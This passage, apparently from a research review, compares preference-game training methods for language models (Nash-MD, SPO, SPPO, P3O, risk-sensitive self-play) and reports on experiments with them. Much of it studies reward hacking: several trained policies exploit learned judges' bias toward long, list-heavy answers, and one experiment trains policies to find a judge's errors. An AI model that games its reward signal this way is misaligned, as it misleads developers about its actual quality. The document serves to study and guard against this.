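This bound requires about 8,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 800,000 at τ = 0.01 to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1. At that divergence, the probability of a response could still be off by as much as 22 percentage points. The bound has the advantage of not depending on the probability of the rarest response. A similar method that plays against the unblended policy also converges, but its guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for long texts.

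The theorem assumes an exact update to the probability of every response. The version for language models takes noisy gradient steps on a neural network and uses a fixed blending weight, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Another remedy is extragradient, which takes a trial step, measures win rates there, and then takes the real step from the original position. In the example cycle without a penalty, this changes the 35% growth per circle to a reduction of about a quarter.

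Developers who keep only the last policy from plain self-play may get a poor one. In the extreme case, each new policy is the best reply to the one before it, so one policy always answers A, the next always answers C, the next always answers B, and the cycle repeats. Any three consecutive policies average to the equilibrium mixture, but each one alone loses two thirds of its comparisons to some rival. To use the average, a developer would have to store the past models and pick one at random for each prompt.

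Averaging the models' parameters takes fewer resources, but it is not equivalent to choosing randomly among the models. Munos and colleagues tested averaging on a summarization task, with a method that also used a moving average of past parameters as the opponent. A language-model judge preferred the averaged model to the final one 65.9% of the time in one setting, but 48.0% of the time in another, where averaging made little or no difference.

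### A language model chooses colors

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether a language model learns the right mixture in games small enough to solve by hand. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to complete a sentence about its favorite color with "red", "green" or "blue". Simulated voters supplied the preferences.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which Gokul Swamy and colleagues introduced in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). SPO samples several responses from the current policy and sets each one's reward to the share of the others it beats. For comparison, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also fitted a scalar reward model to 2,048 simulated choices and trained another copy of Gemma on its scores.

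| Voters | SPO | Scalar reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, three colors, blue is the Condorcet winner | Nearly always blue | Nearly always red |
| Same voters, without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three voters in a cycle | About 33% each | Always green |

With SPO, the model settled on one answer when there was a Condorcet winner and randomized when there was a cycle, as the theory predicts. The scalar method's choice of green in the cycle was arbitrary, since all three colors have the same average win rate.

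The cycle is an easy test, however, because the correct mixture is even and two features of the training also push toward an even mixture. One is a bonus for randomness, which has the same effect as a KL penalty with an even reference policy. The other is a rule that 10% of each batch consist of colors drawn evenly. The training also used the voters' preferences directly instead of a learned preference model. The algorithm as written returns a mixture of all the policies from training, which could be even when the individual policies are not, but the paper describes the result as a single model. A cycle with an equilibrium of, say, 12.5%, 12.5% and 75% would be much more informative, because neither the bonus nor the added samples favor those weights.

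Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on continuous control tasks, in which a policy outputs quantities such as forces instead of text. They report that it learned much more efficiently than methods with a reward model and handled cyclic and noisy preferences. These results support the algorithm but do not show what mixture a language model would learn.

### What the KL penalty does to variety

Few studies measure how varied a language model's responses are after training on a preference game, and most report only win rates. The experiments with a Leader and a Follower provide an indirect clue. Nash-MD's advantage over the original model did not grow when a simulated user could pick the best of five samples from each, so Nash-MD's extra samples were no more useful than the original model's.

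There is more research on variety after training with scalar rewards. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) report that earlier work found RLHF significantly reduces variety. They also cite GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), who argue that this loss is built into the standard objective with a KL penalty, because that objective can only specify targets with a single peak.

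The exact optimum can have more than one peak. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the usual formula, in which training multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/τ). Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their old probability ratio. But small differences in reward have large effects. At τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.05 multiplies a response's probability relative to the other by about 150, and a lead of 0.2 multiplies it by about 500 million.

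*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that every response keeps a positive probability under this formula and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The conclusion is only formally true, since a response with a probability of one in 500 million will practically never appear.

In a preference game, the exponent contains win rates, which change with the policy. In the earlier example of a cycle with an uneven reference policy, the equilibrium at τ = 0.01 gave the three responses probabilities of 34%, 29% and 37%, and their win rates against that mixture differ by at most about 2.2 percentage points. Because these differences shrink along with τ, unlike differences between fixed scores, the equilibrium remains a mixture as τ shrinks. The equilibrium therefore stays varied in a cycle, but not when there is a Condorcet winner.

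Training can also lose variety that the exact optimum would keep. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) studies a choice among several equally good actions and a bad one. Without a KL penalty, policies trained with REINFORCE or GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, eventually choose the same good action every time. An action that happens to come up more often collects more reward, which makes it more likely to come up again. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have documented this kind of collapse in multiple domains.

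Something similar could happen in a preference game with several equally good responses. While worse responses remain, the good response the policy samples most often gets most of the credit for beating them. In a cycle, by contrast, a response that becomes too common starts to lose.

A KL penalty works against this drift but may not stop it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this to the direction of the divergence. KL(π‖target) is large when the policy produces responses that are rare under the target, but only moderate when the policy omits some of the target's good responses. An imperfectly trained policy can therefore keep the divergence moderate while covering only one group of good responses.

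How well the KL penalty preserves variety also depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers. With a KL coefficient of 0.3 on the PantryPlan task, the model scored 0.93 on the paper's diversity measure, about the same as before training, and found a correct answer within eight attempts 82.5% of the time. On another task, MathIR, the same coefficient gave a diversity score of only 0.10 and a success rate of 20.7%. A method that instead rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training reached a success rate of 81.6%, with even less diversity.

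*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, which helps if the original is capable and holds back learning if it is weak. These experiments show the effect of the penalty, but none of them used a preference game, so they don't show what a cycle in the preferences would add.

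### Whether language models can mix when asked

Researchers have also studied separately whether existing models can randomize at all. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six general-purpose models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Foster did not test models trained on preference games.

The Row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the Column player chooses Left or Right. Row earns k times a base prize for Top and Left, twice the base prize for Bottom and Right, and the base prize otherwise. Column earns twice the base prize for Top and Right or Bottom and Left, and the base prize otherwise. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time whatever k is, because that makes Column indifferent between Left and Right, while Column chooses Left with probability 1/k.

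At k = 8, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of their replies when they reasoned before answering, close to the 96% of human players who did so in an earlier experiment. Some of the models calculated the correct mixture first. In all 16 replies that Foster read from Google's Gemma 4, the model calculated it and then argued for a single action.

Foster also told the models which probabilities to use, to test whether they could carry out a mixture at all. When the two probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely option. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies, although correct mixing would have produced about 166. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. Showing the models their earlier choices led several of them to alternate or fill quotas instead of choosing independently.

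A random number generator reduced the average error to 3 points or less for every model. In the game itself, however, some models often did not use it. Gemma 4 called it in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at the higher values of k. Even with the generator available, an opponent who had studied past choices could earn about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six models.

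Despite these failures, a preference game can produce a mixed policy, at least for one-word answers. In the color experiment, a model gave each answer a third of the time. Training sets the probabilities of responses directly, so the model does not have to work out a mixture or decide to follow it. Models that reason before answering may be harder to train this way, since their reasoning can vary from sample to sample and still lead to the same answer.

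The study also shows that a fixed habit can easily look like mixing. At k = 2, Gemma 4 chose Top in half of its replies as Row, but only because it always chose the option listed first and Foster had varied the order. A test of mixing therefore has to sample repeatedly from exactly the same prompt.

### Games that reward steady wins

The ordinary preference game scores a response only by its average win rate, regardless of how much its results vary. A response that beats every opposing response 60% of the time scores the same as one that always beats 60% of them and always loses to the rest.

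Horwitz and colleagues replace this average with a risk measure, which gives bad results extra weight. One of their measures, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst part of the results, such as the worst quarter. Another, entropic risk, gives response y the value

R(y) = −(1/λ)·log E[exp(−λ·P(y ≻ y'))],

where the average runs over the opponent's responses y', and a larger λ puts more weight on those that usually beat y. Both measures value the steady response at 60%. The variable one gets 0% from CVaR on the worst quarter and 9% from entropic risk with λ = 10.

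The regularized equilibrium keeps its form, with R(y) in place of the average win rate:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(R(y)/τ).

The risk measure can make the policy hedge by giving one safe response instead of mixing several. Suppose 90% prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, while a fourth response, D, loses to each of them by 52% to 48%. Without a KL penalty, the ordinary equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the time each and never gives D. With entropic risk at λ = 10, one equilibrium gives D 99% of the time, because D never loses badly. That policy's worst-case win rate is 48%, compared with 50% for the ordinary equilibrium.

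Horwitz and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the distortion that the risk measure introduces, and that extragradient self-play then converges to it. Estimates of entropic risk from a small sample of the opponent's responses are too favorable on average, because the sample often misses the worst ones. In a small simulated game with 15 samples per step, their correction for this bias reduced the final squared error by a factor of about 50.

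Their motivation is broader than this form of risk can address. They want to distinguish a steady policy from one that wins on average but occasionally produces a catastrophic response, but the policy's payoff is still an ordinary average over its own responses, so a catastrophe that occurs once in a thousand responses gets only a thousandth of the weight. This form of risk also misses polarizing responses, because P(y ≻ y') already averages over people. The general framework allows risk over people or prompts, but most experiments consider only risk over the opponent's responses.

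### Results by type of prompt and kind of harm

The experiments started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses with labels for helpfulness and harm. The same judge supplied preferences in training and evaluation. A model that was not used in training rated how harmful the responses were. A policy won a combined comparison only if its response was both preferred and safer.

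On randomly chosen prompts, the policy trained with entropic risk at λ = 10 won 82.2% of combined comparisons with the original model. Its safety win rates were 1 to 3 points higher than those of ordinary self-play, with no loss in preference. The next table shows average combined win rates on the hardest eighth of the prompts in each group, pooled over eight opponents:

| Training | Random | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Most severe harm | Mildest harm |
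|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 22.9% | 28.0% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary self-play | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Entropic risk, λ = 5 | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Entropic risk, λ = 10 | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |

Horwitz and colleagues conclude that risk-sensitive training is better in all cases. The table supports this only for entropic risk at λ = 10, since the other two risk-sensitive policies did worse than ordinary self-play on both groups of harmful prompts. The margins of error, about 5 to 12 points, are also as large as most of the differences. The two ordinary methods in the table compared each response with one opposing response per step, while risk-sensitive training used eight. When ordinary self-play also used eight, it performed nearly the same as the risk-sensitive policies on random prompts. Risk-sensitive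 training had a clearer advantage on conflicting prompts, and the clearest on those with the most severe harm.

For each kind of harm, a policy's score was its combined win rate on its worst quarter of prompts divided by its average, so a perfectly steady policy would score 1. On the most severe prompts, across 17 kinds of harm, the original model scored between 0.10 and 0.32, and EGPO, an ordinary preference-game method, scored between 0.26 and 0.55. The risk-sensitive policies scored at least 0.64 on most kinds. The two best had the highest scores for mental manipulation, physical harm, privacy violations, human trafficking, sexual content and violence. On random prompts, across ten kinds of harm, they scored at least 0.60 on most.

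These results suggest that the improvement does not come from a single kind of harm. But the severe group contains only 100 prompts, or about six per kind if each prompt counts once, so the worst quarter for any one kind may be one or two prompts. The comparison with EGPO may also overstate the new method's advantage. On the hardest eighth of random prompts, a downloaded EGPO model won 4.8% of combined comparisons, while a version retrained in the paper's setup won 27.9%.

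The risk-sensitive policies' win rates also varied less across responses to the same prompt. Their variance was three to five times lower than for the original model and EGPO, and lower than for ordinary self-play with eight opposing responses. Horwitz and colleagues call these outputs more deterministic, but they measured variation in win rates, not in wording or content. A policy could achieve low variance by repeating one safe answer or by giving many different answers of similar quality.

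Both kinds of hedging have appeared in models of about 2 billion parameters, but the evidence for mixing comes only from choices among three color names with exactly known preferences. The steadier results with real responses came from adding a risk measure, so they are not evidence that the ordinary game makes a policy cautious. None of these experiments shows a language model mixing full-length responses because people's preferences form a cycle.

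## Training runs against learned preference models

Munos and colleagues suggested that optimizing preferences directly could avoid reward hacking, but they had no experiment designed to test this. A test needs full-length responses, a learned preference model, and a second judge that is not used in training. Even then, a game-based method could outperform ordinary scalar training for several reasons. It usually has a pairwise judge, a payoff that cannot exceed one, and an opponent that changes along with the policy. Some methods also add pessimism about the judge. The most informative comparisons change as few of these as possible.

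### Five methods on two tasks

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test. On the first task, a T5 model with 770 million parameters summarized Reddit posts, and the judges had 3 billion parameters. On the second, an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model wrote the next turn of a conversation as a helpful assistant, with judges of the same size. For each task the team fitted both a scalar reward model and a preference model to the same human comparisons. They then compared five methods:

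- DPO fits the policy directly to the fixed comparisons, without a separate judge.
- REINFORCE maximizes the scalar reward model's score.
- Nash-EMA maximizes the win rate under the preference model against an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's own past parameters.
- P3O does the same, but its preference model shifts against the policy wherever the data allow it to.
- PRPO is P3O with a scalar reward model. It turns two scores into a win probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the scores shift against the policy.

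Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger model from outside the training loop, compared the results, with each pair presented in both orders. The team tried KL coefficients up to 10 for DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA and kept those that did best in Gemini's comparisons. This gave the three methods an advantage, because a developer without a second judge could not choose coefficients as well. P3O and PRPO used a coefficient of 0.00001, so any protection they had came almost entirely from the shifting judge, not the KL penalty.

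Scalar training led to the usual overoptimization. With a KL coefficient of 0.01 or 0.001, REINFORCE beat the original summarizer in nearly every comparison scored by its training judge, but its win rate under Gemini kept falling. DPO also got worse with long training. A stronger KL penalty prevented the decline, but the policies leveled off at a lower win rate than P3O and PRPO reached.

Nash-EMA leveled off on summaries too, and its best version beat REINFORCE's best in only 51% of comparisons. P3O's best version beat Nash-EMA's 66% of the time. P3O kept its lead with further training, winning 70% of comparisons between the two methods' final versions, after 20,000 steps.

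DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA produced longer summaries than those in the training data, while P3O and PRPO settled at the average length of the summaries people preferred. Some of P3O's lead may come from length alone, because Gemini's instructions described it as a rater who prefers "very short" summaries.

### An evaluator with the same taste

On the helpfulness task, Nash-EMA beat every other method with Gemini as the judge, winning 67% of the time against P3O. Its answers had grown about 40 to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO, and more than half of them were lists. REINFORCE's answers were about as long as Nash-EMA's, and nearly all of them were lists. Lists were much less common in the comparison data.

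The team then changed Gemini's instructions to ask for answers that were helpful but not overly verbose:

| Nash-EMA's win rate against | Asked for helpfulness | Also asked for concision |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80% | 51% |
| REINFORCE | 71% | 55% |
| PRPO | 76% | 42% |
| P3O | 67% | 41% |

Only the instructions differed between the two columns, so Nash-EMA's lead depended on a bias toward long answers that Gemini shared with the training judge. The usual test for overoptimization compares the training judge with a better one, so it cannot detect an exploit that both judges overrate. With only the first set of instructions, Nash-EMA would have looked like the best method on this task.

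One of the paper's hand-picked examples suggests that the extra length was not always wanted. A user who had asked about the world's biggest lake thanked the assistant for a link to photos. P3O's policy replied that the user was welcome, while Nash-EMA's policy wrote a paragraph about the area, depth and beauty of the Caspian Sea.

The second set of instructions isn't neutral either. Under them, the evaluator penalizes a fault that P3O doesn't have, and Nash-EMA's answers won 41% of those comparisons despite their length. Perhaps many users want the longer answers. Human ratings, or comparisons between answers of equal length, could settle this, but the paper includes neither.

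A judge with the opposite bias produces the opposite exploit, like the short requests for more details in the Leader and Follower experiments.

### What pessimism and the pairwise judge each added

Because the five methods overlap, some pairs of them come close to controlled experiments. The table gives the first method's win rate over the second, using the best version of each:

| Comparison | What differs | Summaries | Helpfulness | Helpful and concise |
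|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O against Nash-EMA | Pessimism | 66% | 33% | 59% |
| P3O against PRPO | Pairwise judge | 53% | 59% | 51% |
| Nash-EMA against REINFORCE | Pairwise judge, bounded payoff, moving opponent | 51% | 71% | 55% |
| PRPO against REINFORCE | Pessimism, bounded payoff, moving opponent | 58% | 46% | 59% |

The first row is the best evidence for pessimism. If the penalty for shifting P3O's preference model were infinite, the model could not change and P3O would become a version of Nash-EMA, although the two also used different KL coefficients. Pessimism therefore explains most of P3O's advantage on summaries and on concise answers. It also explains why P3O loses when the evaluator likes long answers, since a pessimistic policy doesn't go far in a direction that the data support only weakly.

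The pairwise judge adds less. Gupta and colleagues take P3O's lead over PRPO as a sign that general preference models are better, but P3O scores only 3 points above even on summaries and 1 point above even on concise answers. Its lead is clear only for helpfulness without concision, where the evaluator's bias toward longer answers makes the comparison less reliable.

The third row includes every change the preference game makes except pessimism. These changes made almost no difference on summaries but a large difference on helpfulness, most of which disappeared when the evaluator also favored concision.

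Pessimism alone was not enough either. PDPO, a pessimistic variant of DPO, learns from the fixed comparisons. On summaries, its last version beat the last version of REINFORCE only 46% of the time. P3O and PRPO generate new responses throughout training, so their judge can shift against whatever the policy has started to do.

It is less clear how far the policies moved from the original summarizer. The paper's text reports a smaller KL divergence for REINFORCE than for P3O and PRPO, but a caption reports a smaller one for the pessimistic methods. If the text is right, P3O moved further than REINFORCE and still avoided the length exploit, which would support the paper's argument that distance from the original model is a poor measure of overoptimization.

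### The opponent in the first Nash experiments

The 2024 experiments of Munos and colleagues varied the opponent systematically but did not include pessimism. The team trained summarizers for 10,000 steps against a 3-billion-parameter preference model fitted to about 93,000 human comparisons. The opponent was Nash-MD's blend of the current policy and the original model, which ranges from plain self-play when the original model has no weight to the original model alone when it has full weight. A baseline maximized the score of a scalar reward model the same size as the preference model. On held-out comparisons, the preference model agreed with people up to 78% of the time and the reward model up to 76%.

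The outside judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model. The table gives each policy's win rate against the scalar baseline under both judges. The figures for the training judge include the KL penalty.

| Weight on the original model | Outside judge | Training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 49% | 74% |
| 0.125 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 52% | 75% |
| 0.375 | 56% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.625 | 44% | 45% |
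| 0.75 | 28% | 34% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 15% | 17% |

The best opponents were mostly the current policy with some of the original model mixed in. Self-play only tied with the scalar baseline under the outside judge, so the pairwise model, bounded payoff and moving opponent together gave no advantage. The gain came from anchoring the opponent to the original model. The size of that gain is uncertain because the win rates for the three best blends (60%, 52% and 56%) do not follow a smooth pattern. The margin of error of about 2 points accounts for the sampling of comparisons but not for chance variation in a single training run.

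Self-play beat the scalar baseline 74% of the time under the judge it had trained with, but had no lead under the outside judge. Some loss is natural, because the baseline had trained with a different judge. Still, most of self-play's apparent gain over scalar training was specific to the preference model it had trained on. The table covers only the final models, so it doesn't show whether the summaries got worse during training.

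The policy trained against a fixed opponent did worst of all the trained policies. It won 94% of its comparisons with the original model, while the others won 96 to 99%, even though it was trained only to beat that model. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that the policy may have overfitted to the preference model's scores against this one opponent. Their own figures suggest instead that it failed to maximize its objective, because it also had the lowest win rate against the original model under that preference model, 93% compared with 97 to 99% for the other policies. A policy that had exploited the preference model should have scored especially well under it.

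A weak training signal seems more likely. Once a policy beats a fixed opponent nearly every time, almost all of its responses earn close to the maximum payoff, and the differences between them are too small to guide training much. An opponent that improves along with the policy keeps the comparisons close. This helps the policy learn but has little to do with resistance to exploits.

The team offered the table as an illustration that the approach can work on a language model, and said it was not a fair comparison with reward maximization. The two approaches used judges of different quality, and the team had not thoroughly tuned each method's settings.

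In the table, the policy with a weight of 0.125 also beat the final Nash-EMA policies in 61% and 73% of comparisons, depending on how slowly Nash-EMA's average moved. Gupta and colleagues compared P3O only with Nash-EMA, the weaker of the two game methods, so P3O's lead over Nash-MD might have been smaller.

### Length growth in self-play

Other researchers have trained larger models against a fixed pairwise judge and measured how long the answers became. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, a different method from the SPO in the color experiment. The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, against PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters that reads both responses together and can represent cyclic preferences.

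Training has three rounds, each on a new set of about 20,000 prompts:

1. The current policy π_t writes five responses to each prompt.
2. PairRM compares all of them, which gives each response an estimated win rate P̂ against the current policy.
3. The responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores become training examples, and the new policy π minimizes (log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P̂ − 1/2))² on them.

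If the policy could fit these targets exactly, each round would be one step of the simple self-play described earlier. But the paper's step size η is 1,000, so an exact step would make a response with a 60% win rate e^100 times as likely. Each round makes one pass over its prompts at a low learning rate, so the policy presumably ends up far short of such targets. The convergence proof assumes exact steps and is therefore weak evidence about how these runs behave.

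For comparison, the team ran DPO and IPO (identity preference optimization) with the same judge, prompts and number of rounds. Like SPPO, both learned in each round from the current policy's own responses. Unlike DPO, IPO repeated this way targets the equilibrium of the preference game, as SPPO does. A version of GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an adjustment for length. GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers, provides a check without a judge.

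| | Average length in characters, rounds 1 to 3 | Length-adjusted win rate, rounds 1 to 3 | GSM8K after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,676 | 17.1% | 41.9% |
| SPPO | 1,855, 2,019, 2,163 | 24.8%, 26.9%, 28.5% | 42.7% |
| DPO | 1,723, 2,028, 2,189 | 23.8%, 24.2%, 22.3% | 32.3% |
| IPO | 1,693, 2,660, 2,760 | 23.8%, 21.1%, 20.1% | 37.5% |

IPO, a method that seeks the equilibrium, clearly overoptimized. Under PairRM, each round's policy beat the one before it, and in the last round IPO beat SPPO. But under the outside judge, IPO's length-adjusted win rate peaked after the first round and then fell, while its answers grew to 65% longer than the original model's. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias toward long answers. They had also chosen each method's settings by its win rate under PairRM, which favors settings that exploit PairRM well.

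SPPO's answers grew by 29%, about as much as DPO's, but its adjusted win rate kept rising and its math score did not fall. All three methods used the pairwise judge and fresh responses in each round, so neither can explain this difference. The equilibrium objective cannot explain SPPO's advantage over IPO. The most obvious remaining difference is the loss. DPO and IPO only push the winner's and the loser's probabilities apart, so both probabilities can fall as long as the loser's falls faster. SPPO sets a separate target for each and uses the estimated win rate instead of a win-or-loss label. The paper credits the regularization in SPPO's update, but no experiment isolates its effect.

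A smaller test partly separates length from quality. When the team estimated win rates from all five responses instead of only the best and worst, the average length of the final answers rose from 1,961 to 2,163 characters. The raw win rate rose from 28.2% to 31.0%, but the length-adjusted win rate barely changed (28.3% to 28.5%). Most of the raw gain therefore seems to come from longer answers.

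The paper also concludes that SPPO did not overoptimize, because choosing the best of 16 answers with PairRM still raised the final model's adjusted win rate by 3.6 points. This is weak evidence, since PairRM could still pick out better answers even if training had made all of them too long. The same selection had raised the original model's win rate by 5.3 points.

### Making the judge less confident

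Later work has tried to correct the judge's signal. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often gives one of two answers a large advantage even when both mean nearly the same thing. SPPO then trains the model to strongly favor one wording over the other for no good reason.

Their method measures the similarity S of the two answers with a separate text-embedding model and moves the win rate toward one half:

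P_new = 1/2 + (1 − S)·(P̂ − 1/2).

With S = 0.9, for example, a win rate of 95% becomes 54.5%. A second term in the loss pushes the model's internal representations of the two answers apart, so that the policy doesn't treat different answers as the same.

Chen and colleagues compared S-SPPO with SPPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. SPPO's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, fell from 31.0 after the first round to 29.8 after the third, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. They call SPPO's decline a severe collapse, but with 500 prompts, chance alone could produce changes of this size. The AlpacaEval 2.0 results are more convincing. S-SPPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 41.0% against SPPO's 38.8%, and each of S-SPPO's two changes to the method helped on its own in a separate test.

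S-SPPO did not reduce length growth. The Llama model's answers averaged 1,899 characters before training, 2,066 after SPPO and 2,287 after S-SPPO. The Mistral model's answers were also longer after S-SPPO, at 2,326 characters compared with 2,163 after SPPO. This makes sense because a long answer and a short one often differ enough in content that the correction leaves most of the judge's preference in place.

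The paper proves that the corrected game still has an equilibrium, because the payoffs remain constant-sum. But even in theory, the correction can't remove a false Condorcet winner, because moving a win rate toward one half never turns a majority into a minority. Any benefit must come from less noisy training steps.

### Training policies to find the judge's errors

If optimization is good at finding a judge's errors, developers could use it to decide which new comparisons to collect. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) tested this with small models in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*. They trained five preference models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on separate sets of about 10,000 comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger language model, labeled the comparisons, and the researchers treated its preferences as the true ones.

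This true judge was not available during training, so the team used disagreement among the five models as a substitute. On held-out comparisons, the models' average prediction was wrong more often when they disagreed more. It picked the wrong response in 8% of pairs in the tenth with the least disagreement and 41% in the tenth with the most, compared with 24% overall.

Two policies then played a game with disagreement among the five models as the payoff. A Leader answered the prompt and tried to keep disagreement low. A Follower saw that answer and wrote another to increase disagreement. The team also considered rewarding the Follower for bringing the average prediction close to 50%, which detects errors slightly better than disagreement does on existing pairs. But the Follower could then get the maximum reward by copying the Leader's answer.

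After 500 training steps, the team compared pairs from the two trained policies with pairs from the same models before training. They flagged a pair if its disagreement would have ranked in the top tenth of the earlier pairs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Pairs flagged and judged wrongly | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| All pairs judged wrongly | 34.3% | 19.4% |

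Training roughly doubled the number of flagged errors per pair. The yield of clear errors, in which the true judge favored one response at least 80% of the time, also rose, from 2.6% to 7.0%.

The last row weakens the case for using the method to save labels. After training, 30% of the flagged pairs were errors. Before training, 34% of all pairs were errors, so a team that had people label random pairs from the untrained models would have found more errors per label. Flagging the untrained models' pairs would have done better still, with errors in about 44% of them. The trained policies save on generating text, which is cheap compared with human labels. (Many of the untrained models' errors may be near-ties, which are less useful to correct. But even for clear errors, the flagged pairs from before training do about as well, with roughly 26% against 22%.)

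Disagreement also does not reveal errors that all the judges share. The five models have the same base model and learned from the same labeler, so they could all overrate long answers without disagreeing. The comparison between Nash-EMA and P3O has the same limitation. Formenti and colleagues leave open whether collecting labels for the flagged pairs makes the preference model harder to exploit.

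The Follower did better when the Leader was also learning. On IFEval, it satisfied all the explicit instructions in a prompt 35% of the time, compared with 28% when the Leader was fixed. A Follower facing a fixed Leader can apparently create disagreement by giving sloppy answers, which are less effective when the Leader is learning. However, the payoff in this experiment is disagreement, so the result does not carry over directly to a preference game.

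In a side comparison, the Leader, which was never rewarded for being preferred, beat a Nash-MD policy 55% of the time under the true judge. This result is unfavorable to preference training, but Nash-MD had trained on the same prompts for only 63 larger steps, and the team did not compare either policy with the original model, so neither may have improved much.

### Whether a pairwise judge is harder to exploit

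Formenti and colleagues also argue that a pairwise judge can be easier to exploit than a scalar one. Suppose there are K responses, people label each pair n times, and true preferences follow a simple score, with P(y_i ≻ y_j) = 1/2 + r_i − r_j. A pairwise estimator without further assumptions learns about each pair only from its own n labels. A scalar estimator learns about a response from all K − 1 pairs that contain it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error on any pair is at most

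√(log(K(K − 1)/δ)/(2n)) for the pairwise estimator, and

√(2(K − 1)·log(2K/δ)/(nK²)) for the scalar one.

With 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, these bounds are 25 and 4 percentage points. The gap grows roughly as √K, and a policy that searches for the judge's largest error would have a larger error to find in the pairwise judge.

The example assumes that a score describes people's preferences correctly, which favors the scalar estimator. If preferences form a cycle, a scalar judge makes errors that more data cannot remove. Real preference models are also neural networks that generalize from one pair to another, and the one that Munos and colleagues trained was slightly more accurate than its scalar counterpart. But that accuracy was measured on ordinary pairs, and a policy can still exploit the model's errors on rare ones.

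The training runs contradict the general claim that pairwise training avoids reward hacking. IPO exploited a pairwise judge badly enough that its answers got worse, and Nash-EMA's policy learned to write the long lists that its judge preferred. PRPO, which has a scalar judge, avoided this through pessimism. A weaker claim, that a pairwise judge delays overoptimization at the same distance from the original model, is still open. Testing it would require curves like those Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured for scalar rewards, with both kinds of judge fitted to the same data. None of these studies provides them.

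## Pairwise language-model judges in training and in released models

Most of the judges in these runs were fairly small networks fitted to comparisons. For open-ended work such as stories, travel plans and research reports, many developers now use a general language model as the judge. The basic method has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge reads them in pairs and names the better response in each pair.
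3. Each response's reward is the fraction of the others that it beats.
4. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that most of these teams use, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely and the rest less likely.

Comparing every pair of responses takes many requests to the judge. A group of G responses has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the response shown first, doubles the number of requests, as *MatrixReward* (2026) notes. A group of 16 then needs 240 judgments, while scoring each response once needs 16. Several methods therefore use rankings or tournaments that skip most pairs. *RRC* (2026), for example, builds its rewards from rankings.

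### How close this comes to self-play

Up to step 3, this is the same as SPO, the method by which a small model learned to choose evenly among three colors. A response's expected reward is its win rate against the current policy, so the incentive is the same as in plain self-play in a preference game.

The estimate of that win rate is rough because each response in a group of eight has only seven opponents. The measured win rate of an average response is typically off by about 19 percentage points. Small groups also miss rare responses, so an exploit with a probability of one in a thousand appears in fewer than 1% of groups. Over 100,000 prompts, that is still about 800 groups, and the exploit can win every comparison in each of them.

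Step 4 changes the incentive further by dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. If the judge ranks eight responses consistently, their rewards are 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. The best one gets a normalized reward of 1.53 whether it is far better than the others or only slightly better. If all eight are equally good and the judge picks at random, the rewards vary less, but the division scales this noise up to the same size. The policy therefore keeps taking full-size steps in nearly random directions near a mixed equilibrium, where every response wins about half the time.

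A judge that names a winner also discards the size of the majority. If 51% of people prefer one response and the judge always picks the majority's choice, that response gets a full win. This changes the equilibrium's weights, as in the earlier cycle with majorities of 80%, 55% and 55%. Some judges' verdicts vary from sample to sample, but this variation reflects the judge's uncertainty, which may not match how much people disagree.

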